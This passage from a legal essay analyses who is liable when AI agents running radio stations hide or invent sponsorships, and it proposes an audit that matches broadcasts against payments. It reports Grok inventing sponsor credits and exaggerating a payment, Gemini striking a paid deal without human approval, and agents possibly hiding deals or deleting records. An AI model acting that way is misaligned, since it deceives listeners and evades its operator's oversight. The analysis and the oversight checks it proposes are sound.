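Sponsors also need protection, because a café that emails a station and gets a price back will reasonably think it has dealt with the station. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that ostensible authority can bind a principal when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to believe that the agent may act for it. Letting an AI agent quote prices from the station's email address looks like such conduct. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that AI agents can deceive people and strategically withhold information, problems that the duties of human agents already address.

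One argument against extending imputation to AI agents is that it rests partly on an employee's duty to pass on what she learns, and software has no legal duties. Another is that it is unclear what an AI agent "knows". An email it read in March may no longer be in the text it works from in June, and its model's training data may contain facts about thousands of companies the operator has never heard of.

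Desai and Riedl worry that treating software as a human agent could encourage courts to give it legal personhood, with its own rights and liability shields. They would use agency law to identify what can go wrong, then address much of it through software design. For example, an operator could limit an AI agent's access to the station's payment system without deciding whether the agent knows anything.

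Imputing an agent's beliefs to its operator can even help the operator when the agent invents a sponsor. If Grok "believed" that xAI had paid, imputing that belief to Andon Labs would make the false credit look like an honest mistake. Ayres and Balkin, whom Kolt cites, avoid this problem by ascribing intentions to AI programs and judging their actions by objective standards. A court would then ask what a reasonable presenter would have concluded from an inbox with no sponsorship deal in it.

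A court could often treat the agent's emails and accounts as the company's own records, and so would not need to impute the agent's knowledge to the company. A company cannot usually avoid notice by leaving its post unopened, and the same should apply to an inbox that it lets software answer. This approach would support a finding of implied knowledge in a civil case, but would not show that any person had the guilty mind needed for a criminal conviction.

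*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) was a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked instead mainly at what the programmer had known, because the trading software followed fixed rules. That test works less well for an agent told to develop a personality and turn a profit, since nobody at Andon Labs wrote a rule about crypto sponsors.

### The first invented sponsor and the hundredth

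The number of false credits is weak evidence of what an operator knew, and it matters less than when the operator learned of the problem. According to The Decoder, Grok once repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days. At that rate, a station would air its hundredth invented sponsor credit about five hours after the first, possibly while everyone at the company was asleep.

Andon Labs certainly knew by May 2026, when it published its report on Grok's sponsors. Suppose that Grok had aired its first false credit before anyone noticed and its hundredth after that report:

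- **FTC deception and EU misleading practices:** notice does not change whether either credit is unlawful. It could make refunds easier for the FTC to obtain, and EU authorities can consider how long a breach lasted and what the trader did to correct it.
- **FTC civil penalties:** the operator has a reasonable argument about the first credit. By the hundredth, its own report shows that it knew Grok invented sponsors. It might not know that this particular credit was false, but a reasonable operator would have checked.
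- **EU professional diligence:** where this standard applies, careful testing before launch might excuse the first credit. Leaving the same fault uncorrected would be hard to defend.

Under the FCC's rules, a second missing sponsorship announcement makes the breach repeated, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In a criminal payola case, a report about old hidden payments does not prove that anyone knew of a new one. A prosecutor could argue willful blindness, which the Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Switching off the agent's email log after reading the report might qualify, but being too busy to read the log would not.

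Earlier enforcement also gives a company notice. Cumulus, a large radio group, settled a sponsorship case with the FCC in 2016 and promised to report new breaches within 15 days. According to RadioInsight, the FCC later alleged 26 more missing or inadequate announcements at seven stations, and also alleged that Cumulus broke its reporting promise by taking nearly eight months to report some of them.

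In October 2021, the FTC sent more than 700 companies a notice listing endorsement practices it had found unlawful in earlier cases. A company that knows from such a notice that a practice is unlawful and engages in it anyway can face civil penalties, even if no specific rule covers the practice.

By the time of the $1 sponsorship, a newer version of Grok was running the station, so the operator could say that its report concerned an older model that invented sponsors, not a newer one that exaggerated a real payment. A regulator could reply that the report had already shown that someone needed to check what Grok said about money.

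Using the report as evidence may discourage operators from looking for faults and publishing them. The fairly implied knowledge standard reduces that problem, since an operator that never looks can still be liable for faults a reasonable operator would have found.

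## Who is liable as the operator

An AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so it cannot pay a fine or obey a court order. If it hides a sponsor, someone else has to be liable. Depending on the station, that could be the licensee, the company that deployed the agent, the sponsor, the developer of the model, the supplier of the agent software or the platform that hosts the stream. Andon Labs fills two of these roles, since it deployed Andon FM's agents and built the software around the models.

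In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, said that an AI shopping assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose web browser includes the assistant, under the main federal anti-hacking statute. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. Because the assistant was a tool, the user, rather than Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's site.

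If courts applied the same reasoning to radio, the operator would be in the user's position and the model's developer in Perplexity's. But a shopper gives the assistant a particular task, while Andon Labs gave its agents a general goal and let them run for months. The decision also depended on the requests to Amazon coming from the user's browser and never from Perplexity's servers, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains. The court expressly left tort claims open, and FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case.

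### The licensee

At a station with an FCC licence, the licensee is the easiest party to hold responsible. Section 317 puts the duty to announce sponsors on the station, and the FCC does not let licensees pass that responsibility to employees or contractors. The FCC developed this principle for people, whom a licensee can question and dismiss, but that is a weak reason to excuse a licensee whose station is run by an agent, because an agent is easier to dismiss than a person.

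It is less clear whether an owner that lets an agent run everything still controls the station. Section 310(d) of the Communications Act requires the FCC's approval for any transfer of a station's licence or of control of the company that holds it. Control can change hands without paperwork, so the FCC looks at who sets the station's basic policies on programming, staff and finances. A licensee may delegate the daily work in all three areas as long as it still sets the policies. If it leases much of its airtime to another station in its market, it must certify that it keeps ultimate control of all three areas.

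An owner might let an agent choose every song, hire freelance reporters and spend the advertising income. Section 310(d) forbids a transfer "to any person", and an agent is not a person. The owner can also rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off at any time. The FCC no longer requires people at the station, since it abolished the rule that each station must have a staffed main studio in 2017.

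However, an owner can lose its licence by failing to control its station, even if nobody else takes control. In 1978 the FCC refused to renew the University of Pennsylvania's licence for WXPN because the university had let students run the station without adequate supervision.

Handing all three areas to an agent therefore probably does not breach section 310(d) by itself, but an owner that also stops setting policy puts its licence at risk. An instruction such as "Develop a personality and turn a profit" would give an FM station very little programming policy. The owner should at least decide on a format, a spending limit and rules for accepting sponsors, and have someone check that the agent follows them.

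An unauthorised transfer becomes more plausible if an outside company controls the agent. For example, a supplier might rewrite the agent's instructions every week, collect the advertising income and pay the licensee a monthly fee. The supplier, which is a legal person, would then be making the decisions that the FCC expects the licensee to make, and the FCC could act against both.

### The company that deployed the agent

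A web station has no licensee, so the company that deployed the agent is the most obvious defendant. The company's best argument is that it didn't write the misleading words or know the agent would say them. Companies with chatbots have already made versions of that argument to courts and tribunals.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for itself. The chatbot had given a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares, while another page on the airline's website gave the correct rule. The tribunal called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) and ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees.

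*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on Barry Sookman's blog, calls the ruling an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools. The ruling helps radio listeners less than it helped the passenger, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care. An airline plainly owes that duty to a customer asking about its fares, but a listener who has never dealt with a station would find it harder to establish.

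A more detailed German ruling followed on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose two managing directors appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, had a chatbot on its website that called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but have no specialist qualification. The higher regional court in Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claim. Its judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, dealt with several defences that an AI-run station might also try:

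- **The chatbot acted autonomously.** The court held that the company was still responsible, because it had put the chatbot into operation and could influence its answers. After receiving a complaint, the company had quickly stopped the false claims with a new instruction and a keyword filter.
- **An outside firm built it.** The company had to answer for its contractor as well.
- **Nobody could have foreseen the answer.** The court did not think foreseeability was necessary, but found that a careful company would have expected both the question and the risk of a false answer.
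- **Consumers know that chatbots make mistakes.** The court found no evidence that people generally distrust them, and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* summarises the test as responsibility for the tool and sufficient influence over it. Andon Labs would meet both conditions, since it set up the agents, replaced models and paused Grok's station. It could fairly argue that spotting one paid compliment among many unpaid ones is harder than blocking the word "specialist", but it also controls the account that receives the payments.

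The court left open whether the result would differ if a user provoked the false answer with a loaded question. That could matter at Andon FM, where listeners have persuaded the hosts to say and play things. Such an exception would not cover a sponsor deal the agent made by email. The court also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so its reasoning may not stand.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision as of June. It describes the doctors themselves as liable, but the judgment is against their company. The directors face detention only if the company culpably disobeys the order.

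Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil action who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, the state's labour federation supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet opposed it.

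AB 316 does not create a new claim, so a misled listener still needs another law that entitles her to compensation. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. An operator cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have expected what the agent did. It can then expect questions about how it tested and supervised the agent. Because AB 316 covers both developers and users, they can also still blame each other.

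EU law divides responsibility among several roles, and an operator can have more than one:

| EU role | Who has it | At a station like Andon FM | Main duty here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | Anyone acting for business purposes, or in the name or on behalf of someone who is | The operator and the sponsor | Not to mislead consumers or disguise advertising |
| Media service provider | Whoever has editorial responsibility | Probably the operator | To follow the media rules on advertising and sponsorship |
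| Deployer under the AI Act | Whoever uses an AI system under its own authority | The operator | To label deep fakes |
| Provider under the AI Act | Whoever develops a system or has it developed, then markets it or puts it into service under its own name | The model's developer for the model, and probably the operator for an agent it built around it | To make AI interactions recognisable and mark synthetic audio |

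Roles under the AI Act, such as provider and deployer, do not determine who is liable for an undisclosed payment. A sponsor can be liable as a trader without holding either role, and a model's developer can be a provider without being involved in the advertising.

### Whether the $45 contract binds the operator

Gemini agreed to a month of advertising for $45 without anyone at Andon Labs approving the deal. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or another program even if nobody on its side knows the terms. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual". According to the drafters' commentary, the intention needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

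A federal statute of 2000 likewise protects contracts that electronic agents make, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Andon Labs would have difficulty denying that its agents' actions were attributable to it, because it gave them email accounts and told them to find sponsors. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson also told readers of Hacker News that they could "try to strike a sponsor deal with them". Andon Labs had also accepted the benefits of the deal once the startup had paid and Gemini had begun reading its message. If Gemini had stopped after a week, the startup could probably have claimed some of its money back.

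Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it treats people who sign contracts for a company as agents of that company. The electronic-agent statutes reach much the same result without treating software as a legal agent.

The best objection is that the drafters were mainly thinking of software that follows preset rules, such as an online shop that charges the listed price, whereas a language model can invent the terms. But the drafters also foresaw in their commentary that AI might one day act autonomously, and they expected courts to adapt the definition.

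Ordinary contract law can protect the operator from many of its agent's bad bargains. If an agent offered lifetime advertising for a dollar, a sponsor that knew or should have known the offer was a mistake generally could not enforce the deal. An operator can also limit its agent's authority, for example by telling sponsors that a person must approve any deal above $500. A limit that appears only in the agent's prompt would not bind a sponsor that reasonably believed the agent had authority.

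If, however, the startup had paid Gemini to present an advertisement as its own opinion, a court would probably refuse to enforce the contract because its purpose was to deceive listeners, but the payment would still trigger the disclosure rules.

### The sponsor

A sponsor knows whether it paid, even if it never touches the station's software. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, an advertiser can be liable for a misleading endorsement or an undisclosed material connection even when the endorser is not. A sponsor therefore cannot avoid liability on the grounds that the host is software. If the endorser is an AI host, the endorser's own liability would in practice fall on the operator.

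A sponsor has a reasonable defence if it ordered an ordinary commercial and the agent turned it into friendly conversation without asking. A startup that spends $45 on a sponsorship can't realistically monitor a station around the clock for a month, but it can tell the agent to disclose the payment, ask for a recording and complain if the disclosure is missing. The FTC says advertisers that give guidance, monitor the results and correct problems are less likely to face enforcement, though it does not promise them immunity.

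Agencies and other intermediaries can be liable for creating or distributing endorsements that they know or should know are deceptive. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court held an advertising network liable for its affiliates' fake news sites because it knew about the deception and had authority to control the content. An agency that buys endorsements from AI-run stations and approves the scripts would be in a similar position, though one that only passed on a sponsor's payment would have a better defence.

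The sponsor has fewer duties than the operator under broadcasting law. It need not announce anything or report a payment it makes to the station itself. In the EU, the sponsor is a trader and can be liable, along with the operator, for disguised advertising.

### The model developer

Unlike an operator, the developer can train a model to disclose payments, and can test whether it favours certain companies, before thousands of customers use it. Making the developer liable would encourage that work. But the developer usually does not know about a station's sponsors, and the operator can override much of the model's default behaviour with instructions.

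Two German rulings could be read as supporting liability for developers. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop spreading a false statement about Campact, a German association, that the @grok account had posted on X. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* reports that the court found it had jurisdiction because the post was in German and aimed at German users. In May 2026 a Munich court issued an injunction against Google because AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, had falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams.

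PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's reasons: the summaries were in Google's own words, they contained statements found in none of the sources, and treating them as ordinary search results would have left victims without a remedy. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) concludes that any company placing a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". That conclusion is too broad to rest on an interim ruling by a regional court. A Frankfurt court had been more cautious in September 2025. It accepted that false AI answers could justify a legal claim but, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, set strict requirements for one.

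In the Hamburg and Munich cases, the company that developed the AI also used it to address the public. Neither ruling establishes that xAI would be liable if Andon Labs rented Grok and put it on the radio. If anything, the rulings support holding Andon Labs liable, because its station addresses the public.

The FTC could pursue a developer for supplying the means of deception, but the Rytr decision makes that difficult when the tool has honest uses and the developer has no reason to know that a customer is using it to deceive people. The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer sold a feature for disguising sponsored remarks, or kept serving a station after learning that the station used the model to hide payments.

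The EU's new Product Liability Directive will add little liability for hidden advertising. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for a defective product without proving negligence, but only for injury or death, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. A listener who buys an overpriced meal kit because of hidden advertising has lost only money, which the directive does not cover.

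Dangerous advice is a harder case. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held under the old directive that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's recitals state that information is not a product. If an AI host gave similar advice, an injured listener could argue that the defect lay in the software that produced it. That claim would not depend on whether anyone had paid for the advice.

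### The supplier of the agent software

A station usually runs the model through another layer of software, which gives the model its tools, memory and standing instructions. Andon Labs built this layer itself. A station that bought it from a supplier might have a good argument that the supplier shaped the agent's behaviour more than the model's developer did. For example, the supplier might use the default prompt to instruct the agent to "weave sponsors naturally into the conversation" without mentioning disclosure.

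The FTC could treat a supplier with such a prompt as an intermediary, or as a company that provides the means of deception. A supplier would be much safer if its prompt required disclosure and the customer deleted that line. The ruling for Perplexity also helps suppliers somewhat, though less if they run the agent and send its emails from their own servers. Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's analysis, comments that the ruling gives courts reason to examine what suppliers do for their users, and that a supplier could become the legally relevant actor by crossing an "undefined and currently invisible line".

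Under the Hamm ruling, the supplier's mistakes do not excuse the company that uses the software. The company might recover some of its losses from the supplier under their contract, but a small station would probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms, which may not allow that.

### The hosting platform and Section 230

A platform that carries an AI-run station earns money from it and can remove it, but may host millions of other streams. In the United States, its main protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which does not treat the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A platform that only carries a station's programme therefore has a strong defence, because the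 station created the programme.

The operator's position is much weaker, because it would have to argue that its own agent's words came from someone else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that generated text fits the statute badly because the user did not write the answer, the developer did not produce that particular response, and the model is not a legal person. Reason gives a simpler answer, that the chatbot itself is the information content provider and the speaker.

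In March 2026, a federal judge in California distinguished between creating an advertisement and distributing it, in two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, compares the cases. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images, and the judge refused to apply Section 230. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 protected the company. *Bouck* failed in June on other grounds, so nobody has yet established at trial what Meta's tool contributed.

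Some lawyers think the judge was wrong in *Bouck*. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that a generative tool should keep its immunity because it works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* also argues for extending Section 230 to generative AI platforms. The argument is plausible for a tool that corrects an advertiser's spelling, but less convincing for one that adds a false claim, since the advertiser did not provide that information.

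Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that courts are increasingly reluctant to dismiss cases early when an AI tool allegedly contributed to unlawful content. Congress has not settled whether Section 230 immunity covers generated content. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked Senator Josh Hawley's bill to exclude it. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal a refusal of Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that platforms will face long lawsuits as a result.

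An operator might have a slightly stronger Section 230 defense if the sponsor wrote the script and the agent read it word for word. But a complaint about a hidden payment concerns what the station left out, and the station decided how to present the script. Section 230 also does not cover traditional FM broadcasts or block federal criminal prosecutions.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects hosting services from liability for their users' content, usually unless they learn it is illegal and fail to act. That protection suits a platform carrying a station's stream, but not an operator broadcasting its own agent's words. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reports that the Munich court did not think the Act barred it from ordering Google to stop.

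### The unread mailbox

Suppose a company owns a small FM station in California and has an AI agent run it. The agent uses a commercial model and agent software from a supplier. A mattress shop emails the agent and offers $600 for two weeks of praise that sounds like the host's own opinion and doesn't mention the money. The agent agrees, the $600 reaches the company's account, and the host praises the shop 28 times. The company's owner never opens the agent's inbox.

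The company is responsible under broadcasting law. It took payment for 28 mentions and never announced that they were sponsored, so the FCC can treat the breach as repeated without proving what the owner knew. The shop has not violated section 317, and it probably had nothing to report under section 508 either, because it paid the station directly.

Consumer law covers both the company and the shop. The company broadcast the deceptive praise, and the shop paid for it and asked the agent to leave out the disclosure. The shop's email making that request is the best evidence against it, and the shop cannot blame the agent for complying.

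The owner's failure to read the mailbox is no defence to the FTC's deception charge, which requires no intent, though it might matter to a court considering refunds or penalties. In *Bouck*, Meta pointed out that software had screened the fraudulent advertisements, and the judge replied that Meta therefore could not claim it "had no idea what was going on". Goldman criticises the judge for not examining when a machine's information counts as a company's knowledge. The criticism is fair, but the mailbox is an easier case because the shop's offer was in plain English in the company's own inbox.

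A listener who bought a $900 mattress because of the praise would still have to prove a claim under state law, including that the deception cost her money. AB 316 would stop the company from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but the company could still present evidence that the shop was more to blame.

| Party | FCC sponsorship rules | Consumer deception | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
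| Company that owns the station | Liable | Liable | Disclosing the payment with each mention |
| Mattress shop | Probably not liable | Liable | Asking the agent to disclose the payment and checking that it did |
| Model developer | Not liable | Probably not liable | Knowing about the concealment, or designing the model for it |
| Software supplier | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Telling the agent to disguise sponsorship, or taking control of the station |
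| Platform carrying the online stream | Not liable | Probably immune | Providing a tool that wrote the deceptive praise |

The FTC could obtain an order against both the company and the shop, because regulators do not have to divide a fixed amount of blame between them. Either one would have trouble recovering anything from the other, since a court is unlikely to help a party to a bargain for hidden advertising. If nobody at the company reads the mailbox, checks the accounts or sets any policy for sponsors, the FCC could also question whether the company still controls its station.

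The result would change if the $600 had gone to a separate company that the owner had hired to produce the programmes and run the agent. Both that company and the shop would then have had to report the payment. If the owner had asked the company about payments and received a false answer, the owner would have a defence under section 317, because it had used reasonable diligence and had not taken the money. An owner that never asked would not have that defence.

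## Detection, proof and penalties

The company with the unread mailbox hid the mattress shop's $600 payment 28 times, but it will face no consequences until somebody notices. American regulators mostly act on complaints and do not routinely listen to radio stations. Listeners have little reason to complain when a paid compliment sounds like an unpaid one.

### How cases come to light

Recent FCC cases have started with people who had a reason to look for violations. In Idaho, the local news site BoiseDev found that a political programme on two AM stations lacked the required sponsorship announcements and was missing from the stations' political files. The programme had run for a year and a half without listeners being told it was paid for, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Why two Idaho radio stations are receiving a $500,000 fine* (2024). Radio World reports that the Idaho Republican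 Party paid for the show at first, followed by a local party official who co-hosted it.

In New York, a petition to the FCC alleged that WBAI presenters had promoted their own nutritional supplements and conferences without disclosing that the programmes were paid content (Advertising Law Updates' *FCC Charges Broadcaster With Violating Sponsorship ID Rules*). A senator's letter prompted the iHeartMedia investigation. Cumulus itself reported some of its later omissions, as an earlier settlement required, but did so months late.

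| Licensee | What the audience did not learn | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulus, 2016 | Who paid for advertisements promoting a project in New Hampshire | $540,000 |
| Cumulus, later case | Who sponsored 26 broadcasts on seven stations | $233,000 |
| Townsquare Media, 2024 | Who paid for the Idaho programme | $500,000 |
| A low-power television station | That guests had paid for their interviews | $60,000 |
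| Pacifica, owner of WBAI | That presenters were promoting their own products in paid programmes | $25,000 |
| iHeartMedia, 2026 | Whether artists got airplay for performing (alleged) | None |

TVNewsCheck's *$500K Political Ad Fine Cause For Concern* reports that the first Cumulus payment was a record for violations at a single station. JD Supra describes the television case, and *Say What?*, a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, gives the Pacifica figure. The biggest payments for concealment at one or two stations involved politics or a disputed public project. A mattress shop's $600 would probably be a low priority for the FCC.

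Employees can also expose hidden deals, which is why iHeartMedia had to set up a hotline and protect whistle-blowers. An AI-run station may have no employees to report them. Andon Labs published the deals Grok invented, but it runs the stations partly to study how agents misbehave. An operator interested only in advertising income would have less reason to publish such deals.

### The evidence an agent leaves

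The FCC's sponsorship rules do not require stations to record everything they broadcast, so a complaint may depend on a listener's own recording. British radio stations must keep recordings for 42 days.

Andon FM's four stations together put out 96 hours of audio a day, more than an investigator could listen to, but software can transcribe it cheaply. A stream that varies by listener is harder to investigate. Shimabukuro describes how an AI-run station could produce different versions of a spoken break by city, language, sponsor or listener preference, though this is not yet standard practice. Everyone in range of an FM station, including the regulator, receives the same plug. With a personalised stream, an official in Washington might never receive the plug meant for listeners in Fresno. The investigator would need test listeners in several places, or the operator's record of every version.

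Starting a station is also easy. K-BOT broadcasts all day using music from Jamendo, a library of freely licensed songs, with voices from ElevenLabs and a "DJ brain" from Lovable AI. It carries no advertisements. Someone who wanted to sell hidden advertising could set up a similar station on a foreign server under a false name, then reopen it under another name after the first complaint.

Sponsors still have to pay somebody. In the 1950s a record promoter could hand a disc jockey cash, but an AI agent has to arrange deals by email, telephone or some other electronic channel and receive money through an account. The sponsor, the email service and the payment company may each hold part of the record of a deal. The model's developer may also have the prompts and replies, though developers often delete these after about a month. These records are much better evidence than the agent's own description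 of what happened.

### Matching broadcasts against payments

An operator can use the same records to find problems before a regulator does. A small station could run this check every night:

1. Save the audio as it leaves the station, with the time, and transcribe it. The agent's scripts are not enough, because some may never air. If the stream varies by listener, save every version.
2. List everyone who gave or promised the station something. Start with the bank account, then add discounts, free services and any promises in the agent's emails and telephone calls.
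3. Connect payers to the names that listeners hear. The bank statement might say "R&J Holdings" when the host says "Dreamland Mattresses".
4. Search the transcript for each payer and its products, and for phrases such as "our sponsor" or "our partner".
5. Where the host mentions a payer, check for an adequate announcement. Where the host announces a sponsor, look for a payment or an agreement.
6. Compare the number and wording of the credits with the amount paid. Also compare how often the host mentioned the payer, or played its songs, before and after the deal.
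7. Send the mismatches to a person who can stop a plug, correct it on air and write to the sponsor.

The agent should not be able to edit these records, or it could hide a deal and then delete the email about it.

| What aired | What the records contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini reads a startup's message | $45 and an agreement | Real sponsor; check the announcement |
| Grok credits xAI and crypto companies | No payment or agreement | Invented sponsors |
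| Grok names a "major" sponsor 131 times | $1 | Real payer, exaggerated sponsorship |
| Gemini keeps saying "Stay in the manifest" | No connected payer | No sign of sponsorship |
| A host praises a mattress shop 28 times | $600 and a request not to mention it | Hidden sponsor |

The check will also raise false alarms, because "Dreamland" could be a song as well as a shop. If a host mentions 300 names a day and the software wrongly links 1 percent of them to payers, someone has to dismiss about 90 false matches a month. If a station has one hidden deal a year, its reviewer might have stopped checking carefully by the time it happens. Sorting the matches by the size of the payment and the number of mentions would help.

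The largest gap in the check is payments kept off the books. A label could pay a relative of the station's owner, or the agent could open a digital wallet that the operator doesn't know about. The check also misses payments for silence. If the mattress shop pays to keep a product recall out of the news, there is no mention to match to the payment.

It also cannot trace steering inside the model, because a payment to the model's developer would not appear in the station's accounts. An unexplained preference is still worth investigating.

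### What the FCC can collect

Once the FCC has a credible complaint, it usually sends the licensee a letter asking for documents and an explanation. If it finds an apparent violation, it issues a notice proposing a fine, and the licensee can respond. The FCC can then drop the matter, settle it or issue a forfeiture order. The iHeartMedia case took about 18 months from the senator's letter to the settlement.

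In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a forfeiture order does not by itself require anyone to pay. AT&T and Verizon had paid fines of about $57 million and $47 million over their handling of customers' location data, then argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings.

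The companies lost by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court found the FCC's orders are not binding and so do not violate the right to a jury. An unpaid fine earns no interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. If the company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue. It must then prove the case from the beginning, before a jury if the company wants one, and the FCC's findings carry no weight. Justice Thomas agreed about the Constitution but would have returned the companies' money because they had paid believing they had to.

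The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, predicts that companies will "simply decline to pay and wait to be sued", and that the government will lack the resources to pursue them all. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious about whether companies will refuse to pay, since a trial is expensive for them too and may damage their reputations. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) expects the Justice Department's judgment to matter more, especially in large, contested cases.

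The department may decide that a small hidden sponsorship is not worth pursuing, because a federal trial over a few thousand dollars would cost the government more than it could win. However, a broadcaster needs the FCC to renew its licence and approve any sale of the station. The FCC may not use an unpaid fine against a licensee, but that ban does not clearly cover the conduct behind the fine, which the FCC has long said it may consider. Licensees therefore still have a good reason to settle.

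That pressure does not work on someone without a licence. Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* describes an operator who has broadcast on 90.1 FM without a licence since at least 2012, despite fines dating back to 2013. He did not dispute the facts of his latest violation but said he could not afford to pay. Raising the maximum fine for unlicensed broadcasting, now over $2.4 million, makes little difference to someone who already cannot pay.

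### What the FTC can collect

The FTC can demand documents and testimony before it brings a case. Many companies then settle by signing an order that restricts their future conduct. A first offence may have few other consequences, because the FTC normally cannot get civil penalties for deceptive advertising alone, as Advertising Law Updates' *What Can You Buy for $51,744?* points out.

The FTC settled two endorsement cases in 2016 and 2017 without a financial penalty. In 2016 the clothing retailer Lord & Taylor settled charges that it had paid 50 fashion influencers to post pictures of themselves in the same dress without requiring them to disclose the payments. It had also paid a magazine for an article that did not mention the payment. In 2017 two YouTube personalities settled a case about promoting a gambling site without disclosing that they owned it. In the Pixel 4 case, the entire $9.4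 million went to the states.

Teami, which sold "detox" teas through celebrity endorsements, paid $1 million in 2020 after the FTC accused it of making unsupported health claims and failing to ensure that the celebrities' disclosures were easy to see. A year later, the Supreme Court removed the main legal basis for such payments.

For decades the FTC obtained refunds under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. It held that an injunction under section 13(b) can stop future conduct but can't make a company return money. The FTC can still seek refunds under section 19, either when a company breaks one of the FTC's rules or through the slower process of winning an order against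 the company first.

Civil penalties are separate from refunds and go to the government. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* lists three situations in which the FTC can seek them:

- The company violated a final FTC order against it.
- It broke an FTC rule and knew, or should have known, that it was doing so. The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) includes the rule on reviews and testimonials among these.
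- It knew that the FTC had already found the practice unlawful in a case against someone else. The FTC's 2021 notices on endorsements, which list hidden ties among the unlawful practices, were meant to establish that knowledge.

The maximum in each case is $53,088 per violation. Agencies normally raise such limits every year, but a government shutdown in 2025 left them without the October inflation figure, so OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* kept the 2025 amounts.

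### The price of 131 mentions

Grok named its $1 payer, so the sponsorship rules would not have penalised those mentions. Suppose instead that an agent on a licensed station takes a dollar from the maker of an investment app, then recommends the app 131 times as a friendly tip without ever disclosing the payment.

The FCC's base fine for a missing sponsorship announcement is $4,000. It proposed fining WLS $44,000, or $4,000 for each of eleven unmarked spots. According to the law firm Lerman Senter, the agency counts each airing as a separate violation. The FCC's *Annual Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties To Reflect Inflation* (2025) sets the maximum fines for broadcasters, and an FCC notice, *Enforcement Bureau Affirms Cancellation of Adjustments of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (2026), confirms that they have not changed.

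| Basis | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| FCC base amount | 131 × $4,000 | $524,000 |
| FCC maximum, each mention a separate violation | 131 × $62,829 | $8,230,599 |
| FCC maximum, all mentions one continuing violation | Fixed limit | $628,305 |
| FTC, first deception with no penalty route available | None | $0 |
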